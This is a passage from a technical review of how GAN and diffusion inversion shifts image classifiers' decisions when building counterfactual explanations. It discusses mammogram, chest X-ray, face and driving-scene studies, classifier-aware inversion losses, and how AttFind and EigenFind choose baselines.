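| | VAE-GAN | VQ-VAE-GAN | Diffusion, strength 0.5 |
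|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.634 |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | +0.7 | 0.0 | −27.3 |
| Decisions preserved | 87.5% | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| Mean absolute change in probability (percentage points) | 9.8 | 10.3 | 23.9 |
| Change in AUC | −0.005 | +0.001 | −0.341 |

With the VQ-VAE-GAN, accuracy didn't change, but 44 of the 271 masses received a different diagnosis. Because there are only two classes, 22 of these must have gone from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right. The reconstructions looked very good by the usual standards, with an LPIPS of 0.047, far lower than any in Chai and colleagues' results for faces.

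Bertrand and Cardei nevertheless consider decision preservation the least informative of their measures. They prefer AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant mass a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC barely changed for the two autoencoders. Bertrand and Cardei argue that the diagnoses that did change were borderline cases, where a small shift in probability can cross the threshold. On this view, the reconstruction kept the diagnostic information.

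That conclusion is reasonable for a whole collection of images, but a counterfactual explanation is meant to explain the classifier's decision on one image. If the reconstruction gets the opposite diagnosis, the explanation starts from the wrong side of the decision boundary, no matter how many other patients are still ranked correctly. Borderline patients may also be the most likely to ask how small a change would have given them a different diagnosis.

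The diffusion model gives a more extreme example. At the lowest noise setting, AUC across masses and calcifications rose by 0.004, which Bertrand and Cardei take as a sign that the diagnostic signal survived. But the classifier's decision changed for 138 of the 520 lesions (26.5%). Accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points because the classifier corrected 58 mistakes while making 80 new ones.

At a strength of 0.5, the diffusion model also shifted predictions towards "malignant" on average, so averaging over more patients wouldn't remove this bias.

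The figures for the autoencoders may not carry over to other systems. The classifier for masses was right only 72.7% of the time, and a weak classifier is likely to have many borderline cases. The classifier that distinguished masses from calcifications was right 91.5% of the time, and between 96.5% and 97.5% of its decisions stayed the same on autoencoder reconstructions. Bertrand and Cardei attribute this to the coarser task, which needs less fine detail, but the classifier's greater confidence could also be part of the reason.

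Other features of the experiment probably made the autoencoders look better. Each one received the lesion's true class label, which could help it produce features of the right class. They also had skip connections, which pass spatial detail around the narrow part of the network. A generator that rebuilds the whole image from a compact code would usually lose more detail.

### Mistakes survive less often than correct decisions

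Bertrand and Cardei don't compare how often reconstruction changed correct and incorrect decisions, but the rates can be calculated from their figures. The classifier was originally right on about 197 masses and wrong on 74. Reconstruction with the VQ-VAE-GAN changed 22 decisions in each group, which is 11% of the correct decisions and 30% of the mistakes.

This isn't surprising, since mistakes often lie close to the decision boundary. The class labels given to the autoencoder may also have helped correct some of them. But people often want explanations because they suspect a mistake. If inversion corrects it, the explanation describes a decision the classifier never made about that patient.

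*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found the same pattern on ImageNet with a different kind of inversion. Its generator rebuilds an image from the classifier's output scores instead of searching for a code that matches the photograph. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the reconstruction kept the original's predicted class 54% of the time when the prediction was correct and 35% when it was wrong. For an ordinary classifier, the figures were 49.3% and 29.9%. The reconstructions looked about equally good whether the original prediction was correct or wrong.

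These percentages are too low to use as estimates for GAN inversion, because the output scores contain much less information than a photograph. But they show that a realistic reconstruction can fail to reproduce the prediction even when the generator takes that prediction as input.

### Tissue slides

In *Generative adversarial networks accurately reconstruct pan-cancer histology* (2024), Howard, Hieromnimon and colleagues compared predictions on real and reconstructed tissue slides. Their generator, HistoXGAN, works from the features that another network extracts from a small piece of a slide. It is designed to reproduce those features, but not the exact positions of cells and other structures. Separate networks then predicted whether each tumour was high-grade, meaning its cells look very abnormal.

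The correlation between predictions on the real slides and on the reconstructions ranged from 0.52 for one set of breast cancers to 0.85 for one set of pancreatic cancers. Howard and colleagues describe the information in the real and reconstructed images as nearly identical. That seems too strong for that set of breast cancers, where a correlation of 0.52 means that a straight-line fit accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the predictions. Even a high correlation doesn't rule out a systematic shift, since it would be perfect if every reconstruction scored one point higher than its original.

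More recent work on tissue slides often checks similarity instead. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) evaluated unedited reconstructions on 1,000 images per dataset. For breast cancer, structural similarity averaged 0.966 out of 1. The similarity between features from UNI2, a large network trained on tissue images, averaged only 0.805 and varied widely between images. The second figure suggests that the reconstructions had changed something a neural network can detect, but UNI2 wasn't the classifier being explained, so neither figure measures b.

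The mammogram results and Zemni and colleagues' figures for driving scenes suggest that, at least for some classifiers, unedited reconstructions can change roughly one decision in ten even when inversion works fairly well. The available accuracy figures for faces are compatible with far fewer changed decisions.

### The gap between real and generated images

A classifier's prediction can differ between an image and its reconstruction because the reconstruction lacks information or because the generator has added features unlike those in the classifier's training images. The second problem is part of the domain gap, the systematic difference between the training images and the images the classifier later receives. GANs leave artefacts that other networks can learn to detect reliably, even when people don't notice them. Training only on photographs doesn't teach a classifier to ignore these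 artefacts.

Chai and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by training the classifiers further on a mixture of photographs and GAN images. For cars, this raised the accuracy of the averaged predictions from 96.9% to 97.9%. The face classifiers also benefited more from GAN variations, on average, if they had been trained on reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, the GAN images gave a small benefit after this training, but accuracy remained below that of the original classifier on the original photographs. Further training can make a classifier less sensitive to artefacts, but it can't restore features missing from the reconstruction.

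This kind of training is useful for building a better classifier, but it doesn't help explain a decision that a hospital's classifier has already made, because it produces a different classifier. The new one may give the photograph and the reconstruction the same score by relying on features that the old one ignored, so an explanation of its behaviour may not apply to the old one. Bertrand and Cardei froze their classifiers because a retrained classifier could learn to compensate for the artefacts and hide a real loss of information.

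Improving the generator avoids this problem. Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, tested three autoencoders built for diffusion models on images of nine types of tissue. They then trained only the decoders further, with a loss that rewards reconstructions for having the same features as the original in UNI, an earlier version of UNI2. Classification accuracy on the original images was 96.3%. The table shows accuracy on the reconstructions, along with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that they computed on a separate set of tissue images:

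| Autoencoder | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.4% | 95.7% | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 0.894 | 0.877 |
| DC-AE | 89.2% | 94.7% | 0.536 | 0.538 |

DC-AE, which compresses the images most, recovered more than three quarters of its lost accuracy while SSIM hardly changed. So the encoder had kept much of the relevant information, but the original decoder had not rendered it in a form the classifier could use. Yellapragada and colleagues don't specify whether they trained the classifiers on original images or reconstructions. If they used reconstructions, a classifier trained only on originals might have lost more accuracy than the table shows.

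### Inversion can undo an adversarial attack

Chai and colleagues also attacked four of their face classifiers with adversarial perturbations, which sharply reduced accuracy. When they inverted the attacked photographs and classified the reconstructions, they recovered much of the lost accuracy for all four classifiers and all three types of attack. The generator was trained only on clean photographs, so it largely failed to reproduce the perturbations, which ended up in the residual.

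This is useful as a defence, and earlier researchers had proposed it as one under the name Defense-GAN. It is also direct evidence that inversion can remove patterns that determine the classifier's answer. If someone asked why the classifier had mislabelled an attacked photograph, the explanation would start from a reconstruction that the classifier labelled correctly, because inversion had removed the cause of the mistake.

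The experiment doesn't show how much inversion changes the scores of ordinary photographs, because they don't contain perturbations designed to have the largest possible effect. Inversion also doesn't clean up every kind of damage. When Chai and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, the optimiser failed to find good reconstructions, and accuracy on them dropped.

### Finding the cause of a changed decision

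Running the classifier on an unedited reconstruction measures b for that image, but it doesn't show which difference from the original caused the shift. If a hat, an earring and the background all differ between a photograph and its reconstruction, a single pair of scores isn't enough to separate their effects, or to tell whether a missing detail or an added artefact was responsible. Bertrand and Cardei suggest that their diffusion model removed the fine texture that helps distinguish benign masses from malignant ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by restoring the texture alone.

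A feature shared by the images whose classification changed can suggest a cause. If most of them show people wearing hats, hats would be worth investigating. But photographs with hats may also have unusual poses or outdoor backgrounds, so the pattern wouldn't show that hats caused the changes.

A classifier's decision can also stay the same while the image regions that influence it change. Bertrand and Cardei compared heat maps of these regions for each original and its reconstruction. On a scale where 1 means identical, the structural similarity of the maps was 0.59 for the VQ-VAE-GAN and 0.64 for the VAE-GAN with one mapping method, and 0.72 and 0.76 with another, although AUC barely changed for either model. The classifier may therefore reach the same diagnosis from partly different evidence, in which case an edit could affect the reconstruction differently from the original even if b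 is zero.

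## Inversion trained to preserve the classifier's output

Reconstructions change a classifier's decisions partly because ordinary inversion ignores the classifier. The search compares pixels and general-purpose features, so an error that flips the decision adds no more to the loss than a similar error in a patch of sky. One remedy is to add a loss term that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and the reconstruction. Researchers have done this both when searching for the code of a single image and when training the generator.

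### Matching the classifier's features

OCTET, a method by Zemni and colleagues, explains a classifier that makes four yes-or-no predictions from an image of a street scene: whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. OCTET's generator builds each scene from 40 "blobs". A blob often corresponds to one object, such as a car. It has a position, size, shape and angle, plus a list of numbers for its appearance. The code z contains these values for all 40 blobs.

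OCTET uses hybrid inversion, starting from the guess of an encoder E and adjusting z by gradient descent to minimise

LPIPS(G(z), x) + L2(G(z), x) + L2(h(G(z)), h(x)) + L2(z, E(x)).

L2 is a distance based on squared differences. The first two terms make the reconstruction look like the photograph. The third term, which is new, compares h, the activations in the last convolutional layer of the classifier being explained, for the reconstruction and the photograph. The last term keeps the code close to the encoder's estimate.

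This term limits b directly. The classifier is a DenseNet, which does little more after this layer than average each feature over the image and take a weighted sum. If h̄ stands for the averaged features and w for the weights, then approximately

|b| = |w·(h̄(x̂) − h̄(x))| ≤ ‖w‖·‖h̄(x̂) − h̄(x)‖.

A small feature distance, unlike a small pixel distance, therefore guarantees a small change in the classifier's score. Even a small change can still move an image near the decision boundary into another class.

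Zemni and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the result:

| Inversion objective | LPIPS | FID | Decisions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 0.423 | 53.3 | 91.3% |
| Without LPIPS | 0.562 | 50.2 | 92.8% |
| Without the pixel distance | 0.427 | 57.0 | 91.4% |
| Without the classifier's features | 0.415 | 54.4 | 73.0% |
| Without the distance from the encoder's guess | 0.418 | 52.0 | 91.3% |

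Removing the classifier's features slightly improved LPIPS but increased the share of images on which the classifier's decision changed, from 8.7% to 27%. Removing LPIPS made the reconstructions look much less like the photographs, but the decision changed on slightly fewer images.

The encoder's own reconstructions, before any search, follow the same pattern. Zemni and colleagues first trained the encoder on generated scenes, whose codes they knew, and then on real photographs as well:

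| Encoder | LPIPS | Decisions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes only | 0.572 | 63.1% |
| Real photographs added, without the classifier's features | 0.548 | 61.4% |
| Real photographs added, with the classifier's features | 0.546 | 71.5% |

Without the classifier's features, training on real photographs improved the pixel distances and LPIPS but not decision preservation. If the later search started from the best of these encoders, the version without the classifier's features lowered LPIPS by about a quarter, from 0.546 to 0.415, but raised decision preservation by only 1.5 percentage points.

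The remaining 8.7% still matters because a decision that inversion has already changed will probably count as a success. Each of the four decisions has only two possible answers, and OCTET always aims for the opposite of the original one. OCTET's success rates reach about 99%, but they don't measure how many of those successes came from inversion.

The classifier term does not make the reconstruction look like the photograph either. Zemni and colleagues say that inversion is the main reason their counterfactuals sometimes differ from the original in many places, and that the edit itself does not increase LPIPS further.

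The method also needs access to the classifier's internals, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic program and receives only its answers couldn't use OCTET's third term. OCTET's running time is moderate, at about 28 seconds per image when it processes 16 at once, and inversion accounts for 85% of that.

### Training the generator with the classifier

OCTET can find a better code, but it can't make its generator draw something it never learned to draw. *Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, which trains the generator, the encoder and a discriminator together, with the classifier C already in place and fixed. The training loss is

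L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The first term is the usual GAN loss, and the second is StyleGAN2's penalty for keeping the mapping from codes to images smooth. The third compares the original with its reconstruction, using the L1 distance, LPIPS and the distance between their codes. The last is the classifier loss,

L_cls = KL(C(x̂) ‖ C(x)),

which is zero only when the classifier gives both images the same probabilities.

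Because this loss compares probabilities, it penalizes a given score shift less when the classifier is confident. In the earlier smile example, inversion moved the score from −0.8 to −0.1. This raised the probability of "smiling" from 31.0% to 47.5%, and L_cls is 0.059. The same shift of 0.7 from −4 to −3.3 raises the probability from 1.8% to 3.6%, and L_cls is only 0.007. StylEx can therefore preserve confident decisions well and still leave a sizeable b in their scores.

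StylEx also gives the generator the classifier's output for the original image, appended to the encoder's code, so the reconstruction is G(E(x), C(x)). This encourages the generator to represent features that affect the output. But the generator receives that output even when the code omits the features that produced it. If the code omits a lesion from a retinal image classified as diseased, the generator could add a typical lesion in a typical place. The reconstruction would then match the original's score without showing the patient's actual lesion.

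To test the benefit of involving the classifier, *Explaining in Style* compared StylEx with a version that had neither the classifier loss nor the classifier's output as an input. For 1,000 random images in each domain, it searched for up to ten coordinates of the code that would change the classifier's decision when edited. The share of decisions that flipped was:

| Classifier | Without the classifier in training | With it |
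|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The retinal result follows from the collapse described earlier. Without the classifier in training, the generator produced only "healthy" retinas, so no edit could show the disease. Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, probably because a generator has to learn the main signs of age and gender anyway to draw a convincing face. Signs of disease in a leaf or a retina are small, so a generator can leave them out and still produce realistic images.

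These figures measure whether an edit can flip the decision, not whether the reconstruction was faithful. A generator could flip every decision and still reconstruct each patient's blood vessels incorrectly. The comparison also removed two components at once, so it can't show whether the classifier loss or the extra input caused the improvement.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers for photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some edits showed well-known signs of disease. For example, one edit for the cataract classifier changed the spokes that a common type of cataract forms in the lens. A generator can produce such an edit only if it has learned to draw the sign.

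But experts couldn't describe or make sense of every change, and one expert in each field had selected the edits for discussion partly because they were clear and realistic. The examples therefore don't show how often StylEx learns a recognisable feature. Lang and colleagues also warn that their workflow is meant for studying models and datasets, and may not reliably explain a classifier's output for a particular image.

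Training each of their generators took eight days on four Google TPU chips. Each new classifier needs a new generator, whereas Cohen and colleagues' X-ray autoencoder works with any differentiable classifier.

### Keeping pacemakers in chest X-rays

Matching the output of one classifier doesn't preserve details that the classifier ignores. A heart classifier may give the same answer with or without a pacemaker, but a radiologist who sees the pacemaker vanish may think the explanation shows a different patient. *Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023) adds a loss to preserve such details to a GAN that explains chest X-ray classifiers.

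Their generator receives the encoder's code and a desired probability c, and produces an image that should get that probability from the classifier. A KL term penalises any difference between c and the classifier's output for the generated image. To reconstruct the original, they set c to the classifier's output for the original, so the KL term has nearly the same purpose as in StylEx. It is coarser, though, because the generator receives c only as one of ten equal ranges. The lowest range, from 0 to 10%, covers every logit below −2.2.

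For the reconstruction itself, they use the loss

Σⱼ [Σ Sⱼ(x)·|x − x′| / Σ Sⱼ(x)] + KL(O(x) ‖ O(x′)),

where x′ is the reconstruction and the inner sums run over pixels. S is a network that divides the X-ray into regions such as the heart and the lungs, and Sⱼ(x) marks the pixels of region j. The first part averages the error within each region and then adds up the averages. In an average over the whole image, an organ that covers 5% of the picture would contribute only 5% of the weight. Averaging by region makes each of its pixels count 20 times as much.

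The second part uses O, an object detector trained to find devices such as pacemakers. It finds boxes in the original that may contain a device, then estimates the probability for each box in both the original and the reconstruction. If the reconstruction loses a pacemaker, these probabilities change a lot, even if few pixels change.

Singla and colleagues apply the loss to an unedited reconstruction and to an image that the generator has edited and then changed back. They compared it with a plain L1 distance over the whole image. Among originals in which the detector had found a device, it found one again in the counterfactual at these rates:

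| Device | Plain L1 | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 40% | 52% |
| Other hardware | 32% | 63% |

The improvement is large, but according to the detector, about half of the pacemakers still disappeared. The test used edited images, so it doesn't show how many pacemakers inversion alone removed. The detector is also right only about 80% of the time. The loss uses the same detector, so the generator may have learned to trigger the detector without drawing a proper pacemaker.

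A preprint with the same title, *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021), provides a more independent comparison, using the features of a separate network to compare counterfactuals with their originals. The counterfactual made with the new loss was closer to the original than the one made with plain L1 for 79% of the X-rays with pacemakers and 87% of those with other hardware. These percentages don't measure how close the counterfactuals were. According to the preprint, the GAN still loses small details, including devices and the outlines of breasts.

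Giving the classifier more influence can also make images less realistic. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) describes a VAE with a built-in classifier and a loss that keeps its counterfactuals consistent with that classifier. Increasing the weight of this loss improved consistency but raised FID. One explanation the paper offers is that more of the counterfactuals then lie near the decision boundary, where there are few real images to learn from.

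### Matching the output without restoring the feature

A classifier term can also restore the classifier's score without restoring the feature that inversion lost. Suppose inversion removes a car's brake lights and the score falls. The optimiser can reduce the loss by putting the lights back, but it might instead add a faint pattern that raises the score by the same amount. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which attaches a fixed classifier to its generator during training, raises the related concern that its classifier loss might produce adversarial examples.

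Such a pattern would be worse than an ordinary reconstruction error. Without the classifier term, the missing brake lights would lower the score and make b nonzero, so the user could tell that something was missing. The pattern would bring b to zero without restoring the lights. An edit meant to switch them off would then have nothing to remove, so the edit effect e would be close to zero and the user could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores brake lights.

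This risk depends on how much the optimiser can change. If it could change every pixel, an invisible pattern would be as easy to find as an ordinary adversarial example. OCTET searches only among codes for a fixed generator, so it can find only patterns that the blobs can produce. StylEx and the X-ray method train the generator's weights to preserve the classifier's output across thousands of images, which makes it easier for the generator to learn a pattern that affects that output. The discriminator should discourage obvious artefacts, but it could fail to catch faint ones.

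OCTET addresses this objection by matching features instead of only the output. Zemni and colleagues argue that the last convolutional layer contains both the decision and the visual content that led to it. Matching this layer is much stricter than matching the score, which is a single number that many different images can produce. For a scene of 512 by 256 pixels, this layer of the DenseNet has 1,024 features at each of 128 positions. A pattern could substitute for a brake light only if it produced roughly the same features in roughly the right place.

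That makes a false match less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the features come from the same network as the decision, and one misleading pattern can produce a false match in both. The features might also change very little when an object disappears. When Zemni and colleagues removed the fourth term, which keeps the code near the encoder's estimate, some objects vanished from the reconstructions, especially grey cars that blended into the road. The feature term was still in use, and decision preservation stayed at 91.3%, so that score didn't reveal the missing cars. Perhaps the classifier had never detected them.

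StylEx may have less protection. Lang and colleagues describe the loss as also matching activations inside the classifier, but the formula in their supplement compares only the outputs, as in the original version.

A user study gives some evidence that OCTET's explanations contain real, visible features. Zemni and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier, in which cars on the left could affect the decision about turning right. They showed 20 people a set of scenes with the classifier's decisions and OCTET's counterfactuals, and showed another 20 only the scenes and decisions. Thirteen people in the first group mentioned the left side when they described the classifier's behaviour, and nobody in the second group did. Faint patterns would not have led them to the flaw. The test shows that a set of explanations can reveal a large, general bias, but it does not show that each reconstruction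 kept the details behind its own decision.

The X-ray preprint has more troubling evidence. Singla and colleagues trained another detector to recognise a healthy costophrenic recess, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall, and used it only for evaluation. Pleural effusion makes this corner blunt. The average scores, where a higher score means a healthier corner, were:

| | Classified as no effusion | Classified as effusion |
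|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The classifier gave every image in this comparison a probability below 20% or above 80%, so the counterfactuals were clear cases by its output. The detector measured a much smaller difference. Adding effusion to healthy X-rays moved its average from 0.69 to 0.56, about half the way to real X-rays with effusion. Removing effusion moved it from 0.42 to 0.61, about 70% of the way to healthy ones.

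The visible anatomy changed in the right direction, so the edits weren't just invisible patterns. But the classifier's output changed more than the corner of the lung did, as one would expect if something else, such as an artefact or another real sign of effusion, caused part of the change in output. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the detector performs poorly, and it may also work differently on generated images.

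An inversion method that never uses the classifier, such as the diffusion model of Kumar and colleagues, avoids this problem. In their work, the classifier's outputs on originals and reconstructions matched closely, and this couldn't have come from training the model to preserve those outputs.

### A check with a second classifier

For methods that do use the classifier, a second classifier could help distinguish restored features from false matches. The idea has precedents for edited images. Some earlier studies of bias in face classifiers used a separate "oracle" network to check which attributes the edits had changed, and Cao and colleagues' stronger galaxy classifier rejected many counterfactuals that the weaker one accepted. No published study appears to have done this for unedited reconstructions made with and without a classifier term. The check would have four steps:

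1. Train a second classifier for the same task, with a different design and, if possible, different photographs. Keep it out of every loss.
2. Invert the same test images with and without the classifier term.
3. Run both classifiers on the originals and on both sets of reconstructions.
4. Compare how much the classifier term improves decision preservation for each classifier, and how much it reduces the average size of b.

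Suppose the term raises decision preservation from 73% to 91% for the first classifier. If preservation for the second classifier rises from 74% to 88%, the term has probably restored features that both classifiers use. If it stays at 74%, the improvement is specific to the first classifier.

An improvement specific to the first classifier doesn't prove that the match is false, because inversion might have restored a real feature that the second classifier ignores, like the cars on the left in the user study. A false match could also produce an improvement for both classifiers, since Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. A very different second classifier is less likely to share a false match, but also more likely to rely on different real features.

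Checking for the feature itself would help in both cases. Someone who doesn't know which reconstructions used the classifier term could count the visible brake lights or pacemakers in the originals and the reconstructions. If the term restores the decisions but not the brake lights, the match is suspect, regardless of which classifiers accept it.

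## Comparing the edited image with the original or with its reconstruction

Even inversion that takes the classifier into account leaves some reconstruction shift b. Comparing the edited image's score with the original's measures b + e, where e is the effect of the edit, while comparing it with the reconstruction's score measures e alone. Published methods differ in which comparison they use, and some don't make clear which.

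### Baselines in published methods

Denton and colleagues define the sensitivity of their smile classifier to an edit d as

S = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))],

where f is the probability of "smiling" and E is the average over random codes z. A companion measure replaces f with the yes-or-no decision, which gives the flips to "smiling" minus the flips away from it. The generator makes both images. Denton and colleagues mention that the codes could instead come from an encoder applied to real photographs. Even then, f(G(z)) would be the score of the reconstruction, and b would stay out of the result.

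Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, use the original as the baseline. They adapted StylEx to chest X-rays and explained classifiers for three conditions: an enlarged heart, pleural effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Their search algorithm, EigenFind, has four steps:

1. Factorise the generator's style layers to find the k directions in which moving the code changes the styles most. In the experiments, k was 8.
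2. Encode each X-ray x, move its code a distance d along each direction v, both forwards and backwards, and record C(G(E(x) + dv)) − C(x), where C is the classifier's output.
3. Average these changes over all X-rays and rank the directions.
4. Start with the top direction and keep every edited image that reaches the other class. Try the next direction on the X-rays that are left.

C(x) is the classifier's output for the original image, so each recorded change is b + e. The code that Atad and colleagues released, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), confirms this, since it runs the classifier on each real X-ray and each edited image but never on the unedited reconstruction.

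AttFind, the search algorithm in *Explaining in Style*, changes one StyleSpace coordinate at a time and records C(x̃) − C(x), using the logit of the target class. In this formula, x could be either the photograph or its reconstruction.

The available evidence suggests that AttFind compares the edited image with the reconstruction. CAMP-eXplain-AI's translation of AttFind into another programming framework subtracts the classifier's output on the image decoded from the unedited code, although a comment beside the line calls it the logit for the "original image". A function in the same release, marked as coming from the StylEx paper, discards an image as unstable if more than 750 of its recorded effects exceed 0.3 in size. Each image has 12,160 recorded effects, from 3,040 coordinates, two directions and two classes. If the photograph were the baseline, a shift of 0.5 caused by reconstruction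 would be added to nearly all of them, and the function would discard the image even if most coordinates did nothing.

van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated part of the StylEx work. They ran AttFind with only the classifier, the generator and 250 latent codes of face photographs as inputs, and found the same top attributes for perceived age. These inputs also fit a reconstruction baseline, since the generator turns a code into a reconstruction, not the original photograph. But they don't discuss the baseline, and their translated program may differ from the one that produced the published figures.

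For one face, *Explaining in Style* gives a probability of 17%, but van de Geijn and colleagues got 39% from both their own copy of the classifier and the one in the published notebook. The discrepancy is unexplained. It could have arisen because one figure was computed from the photograph and the other from its reconstruction, or because the model versions differed.

| Method | Image before the edit | What the difference measures |
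|---|---|---|
| Denton and colleagues | generated from a random code | e, for a generated face |
| EigenFind | original X-ray | b + e |
| AttFind, as translated by CAMP-eXplain-AI | reconstruction | e |

### Where the shift cancels

For a given image, b is the same whichever direction the edit takes, because every edit starts from the same reconstruction. The average of b over a set of images is therefore the same for every direction too, and it can't change their order. Suppose the average shift is +0.4:

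| Direction | Average edit effect | Average change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The ranking is A, B, C with either baseline, so EigenFind's choice of baseline does not affect it. Someone who only wants to know which direction matters most can ignore b.

The measured size of an effect depends on whether the edited image is compared with the original or with its reconstruction. Direction A is 80% stronger than B when measured from the reconstruction but only 44% stronger when measured from the original. Direction C pushes images away from the target class, but appears to push them towards it when measured from the original.

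### Thresholds and discarded directions

The shift also matters whenever an algorithm compares a change with a fixed number. AttFind counts an image as explained once its change exceeds a threshold t, removes it, and recalculates the averages from the images that are left. Suppose t = 1 and there are two images:

| | Shift b | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
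| Image 2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A ranks first with either baseline. When changes are measured from the reconstructions, A explains neither image, so both remain under consideration and B ranks second. When they are measured from the originals, A changes image 1 by 1.1 and image 2 by 0.5. Image 1 is then removed, and C ranks second because it has a larger effect than B on image 2. The shift therefore changes the ranking even though it averages zero. EigenFind avoids this particular problem because it calculates its averages only once.

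AttFind also discards any coordinate that raises the target score on average whether it moves up or down, on the grounds that its effect is inconsistent. Take a coordinate with an average effect of +0.3 in one direction and −0.2 in the other. That is consistent, but with an average shift of +0.4 the changes from the originals are +0.7 and +0.2, and the rule discards it. In general, it discards a coordinate when

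min(ē₊, ē₋) + b̄ > 0,

where ē₊ and ē₋ are the average edit effects in the two directions. A negative b̄ does the reverse and can save a coordinate that really is inconsistent. With effects of +0.3 and +0.1 and a shift of −0.2, the measured changes are +0.1 and −0.1.

If AttFind uses the reconstruction, it escapes this problem. EigenFind doesn't, because its released code applies the same rule to changes measured from the originals. By default it also measures them in probabilities, which makes the rule more fragile. Healthy X-rays start with a low probability of disease, so an edit away from disease has little room to lower it. Here are invented averages for a strong direction:

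| | Average probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Originals | 3% |
| Reconstructions | 7% |
| Edited towards disease | 67% |
| Edited away from disease | 4% |

The two effects are +60 and −3 percentage points when measured from the reconstructions, as expected for a direction that controls the disease. Measuring from the originals adds an average of four points to each, giving +64 and +1, which is enough to make the code set both to zero and move the direction far down the ranking. EigenFind did find directions that flipped most X-rays, so this can't have happened to every useful direction, but it may have missed some this way.

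### EigenFind's success rate

Atad and colleagues tested both algorithms on 600 random X-rays for each disease and report the share for which a counterfactual could be made:

| | AttFind | EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94% | 94% |
| Enlarged heart | 96% | 95% |
| Pleural effusion | 94% | 91% |
| Search time | 12 hours | 5 minutes |

An X-ray counts as explained by EigenFind if the classifier assigned the original to one class and an edited version to the other. If inversion alone had already changed the class, any edit that didn't change it back would count. Atad and colleagues don't report how often the class changed before the edit, so these figures don't show how many of the flips came from inversion.

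The possible damage to the overall rate is limited, though. Let R be the reported success rate and q the share of images that inversion had already flipped, and assume that all of those stay flipped after the edit. The success rate among the remaining images is then

(R − q)/(1 − q).

With R = 91%, a q of 10% gives 90% and a q of 30% gives 87%, so EigenFind's directions would still be able to flip most X-rays. Inversion could also have lowered the reported rate by moving some X-rays away from the target class before the edit. The effect on individual explanations is much larger. If q were 30%, the classifier's output would have changed for 30% of the patients without any edit, and the features that the edit added would not be the reason for the change.

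The true q may be small, because StylEx's training penalises changes in the classifier's output. Running the classifier once on the unedited reconstructions would show whether it is.

The comparison between the two algorithms is less reliable. In the released code, AttFind counts flips relative to the reconstruction, while EigenFind counts them relative to the original. If the published figures came from this code, the two columns measure slightly different things. The three-point gap for pleural effusion is 18 of 600 X-rays, which a difference in baseline could easily produce. The more important result, the saving in time, doesn't depend on the baseline.

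### What viewers see

The choice of baseline affects how pictures are interpreted as well as how they are scored. Atad and colleagues print each original X-ray above its counterfactual. In one pair the heart becomes wider, in another signs of fluid appear at the edge of the lung, and in a third a pacemaker appears. They take the pacemaker as a sign that the model has learned to associate such devices with heart disease. This may be right, but inversion could also have introduced the pacemaker. Any rib that moved or texture that disappeared during inversion also looks like part of the explanation.

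Radiologists from their university hospital first listed the main signs and possible secondary findings for each disease. Atad and colleagues then took ten random X-rays that the classifier had labelled healthy and moved the images' codes along each of the three most significant directions. The radiologists noted which of the listed signs were present in the results. For every disease, they found at least one sign along all three directions and most of the main signs along at least one.

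This is good evidence that the generated images contain recognisable signs of disease, but weaker evidence that the edits put them there. All three edited versions of an X-ray start from the same reconstruction, so a sign introduced by inversion would appear along all three directions, as would the most important sign of the disease. Some signs could even have been present in the originals, since their healthy labels came from the classifier. The published table has a column for each direction but none for the unedited reconstructions or the originals, and it doesn't give the number of images in which the radiologists saw each sign.

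It isn't clear which "before" images the radiologists saw, if any. The released code has a mode for preparing surveys, which saves each unedited reconstruction in a file with "original" in its name. Radiologists who received those files would have compared the edited image with the reconstruction. That is the better comparison for judging the edit, though they would have believed the reconstruction was a patient's actual X-ray. But this mode may not have produced the images for the published evaluation. It saves up to eight images for each direction, those with the largest measured change, whereas Atad and colleagues describe ten chosen at random.

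A gallery of the images with the largest change from the original will tend to contain those that inversion shifted furthest towards the target. Suppose two X-rays have edit effects of 1.0 and 1.2, and inversion shifts them by +0.8 and −0.1. Their measured changes are 1.8 and 1.1, so the X-ray with the weaker edit effect ranks first.

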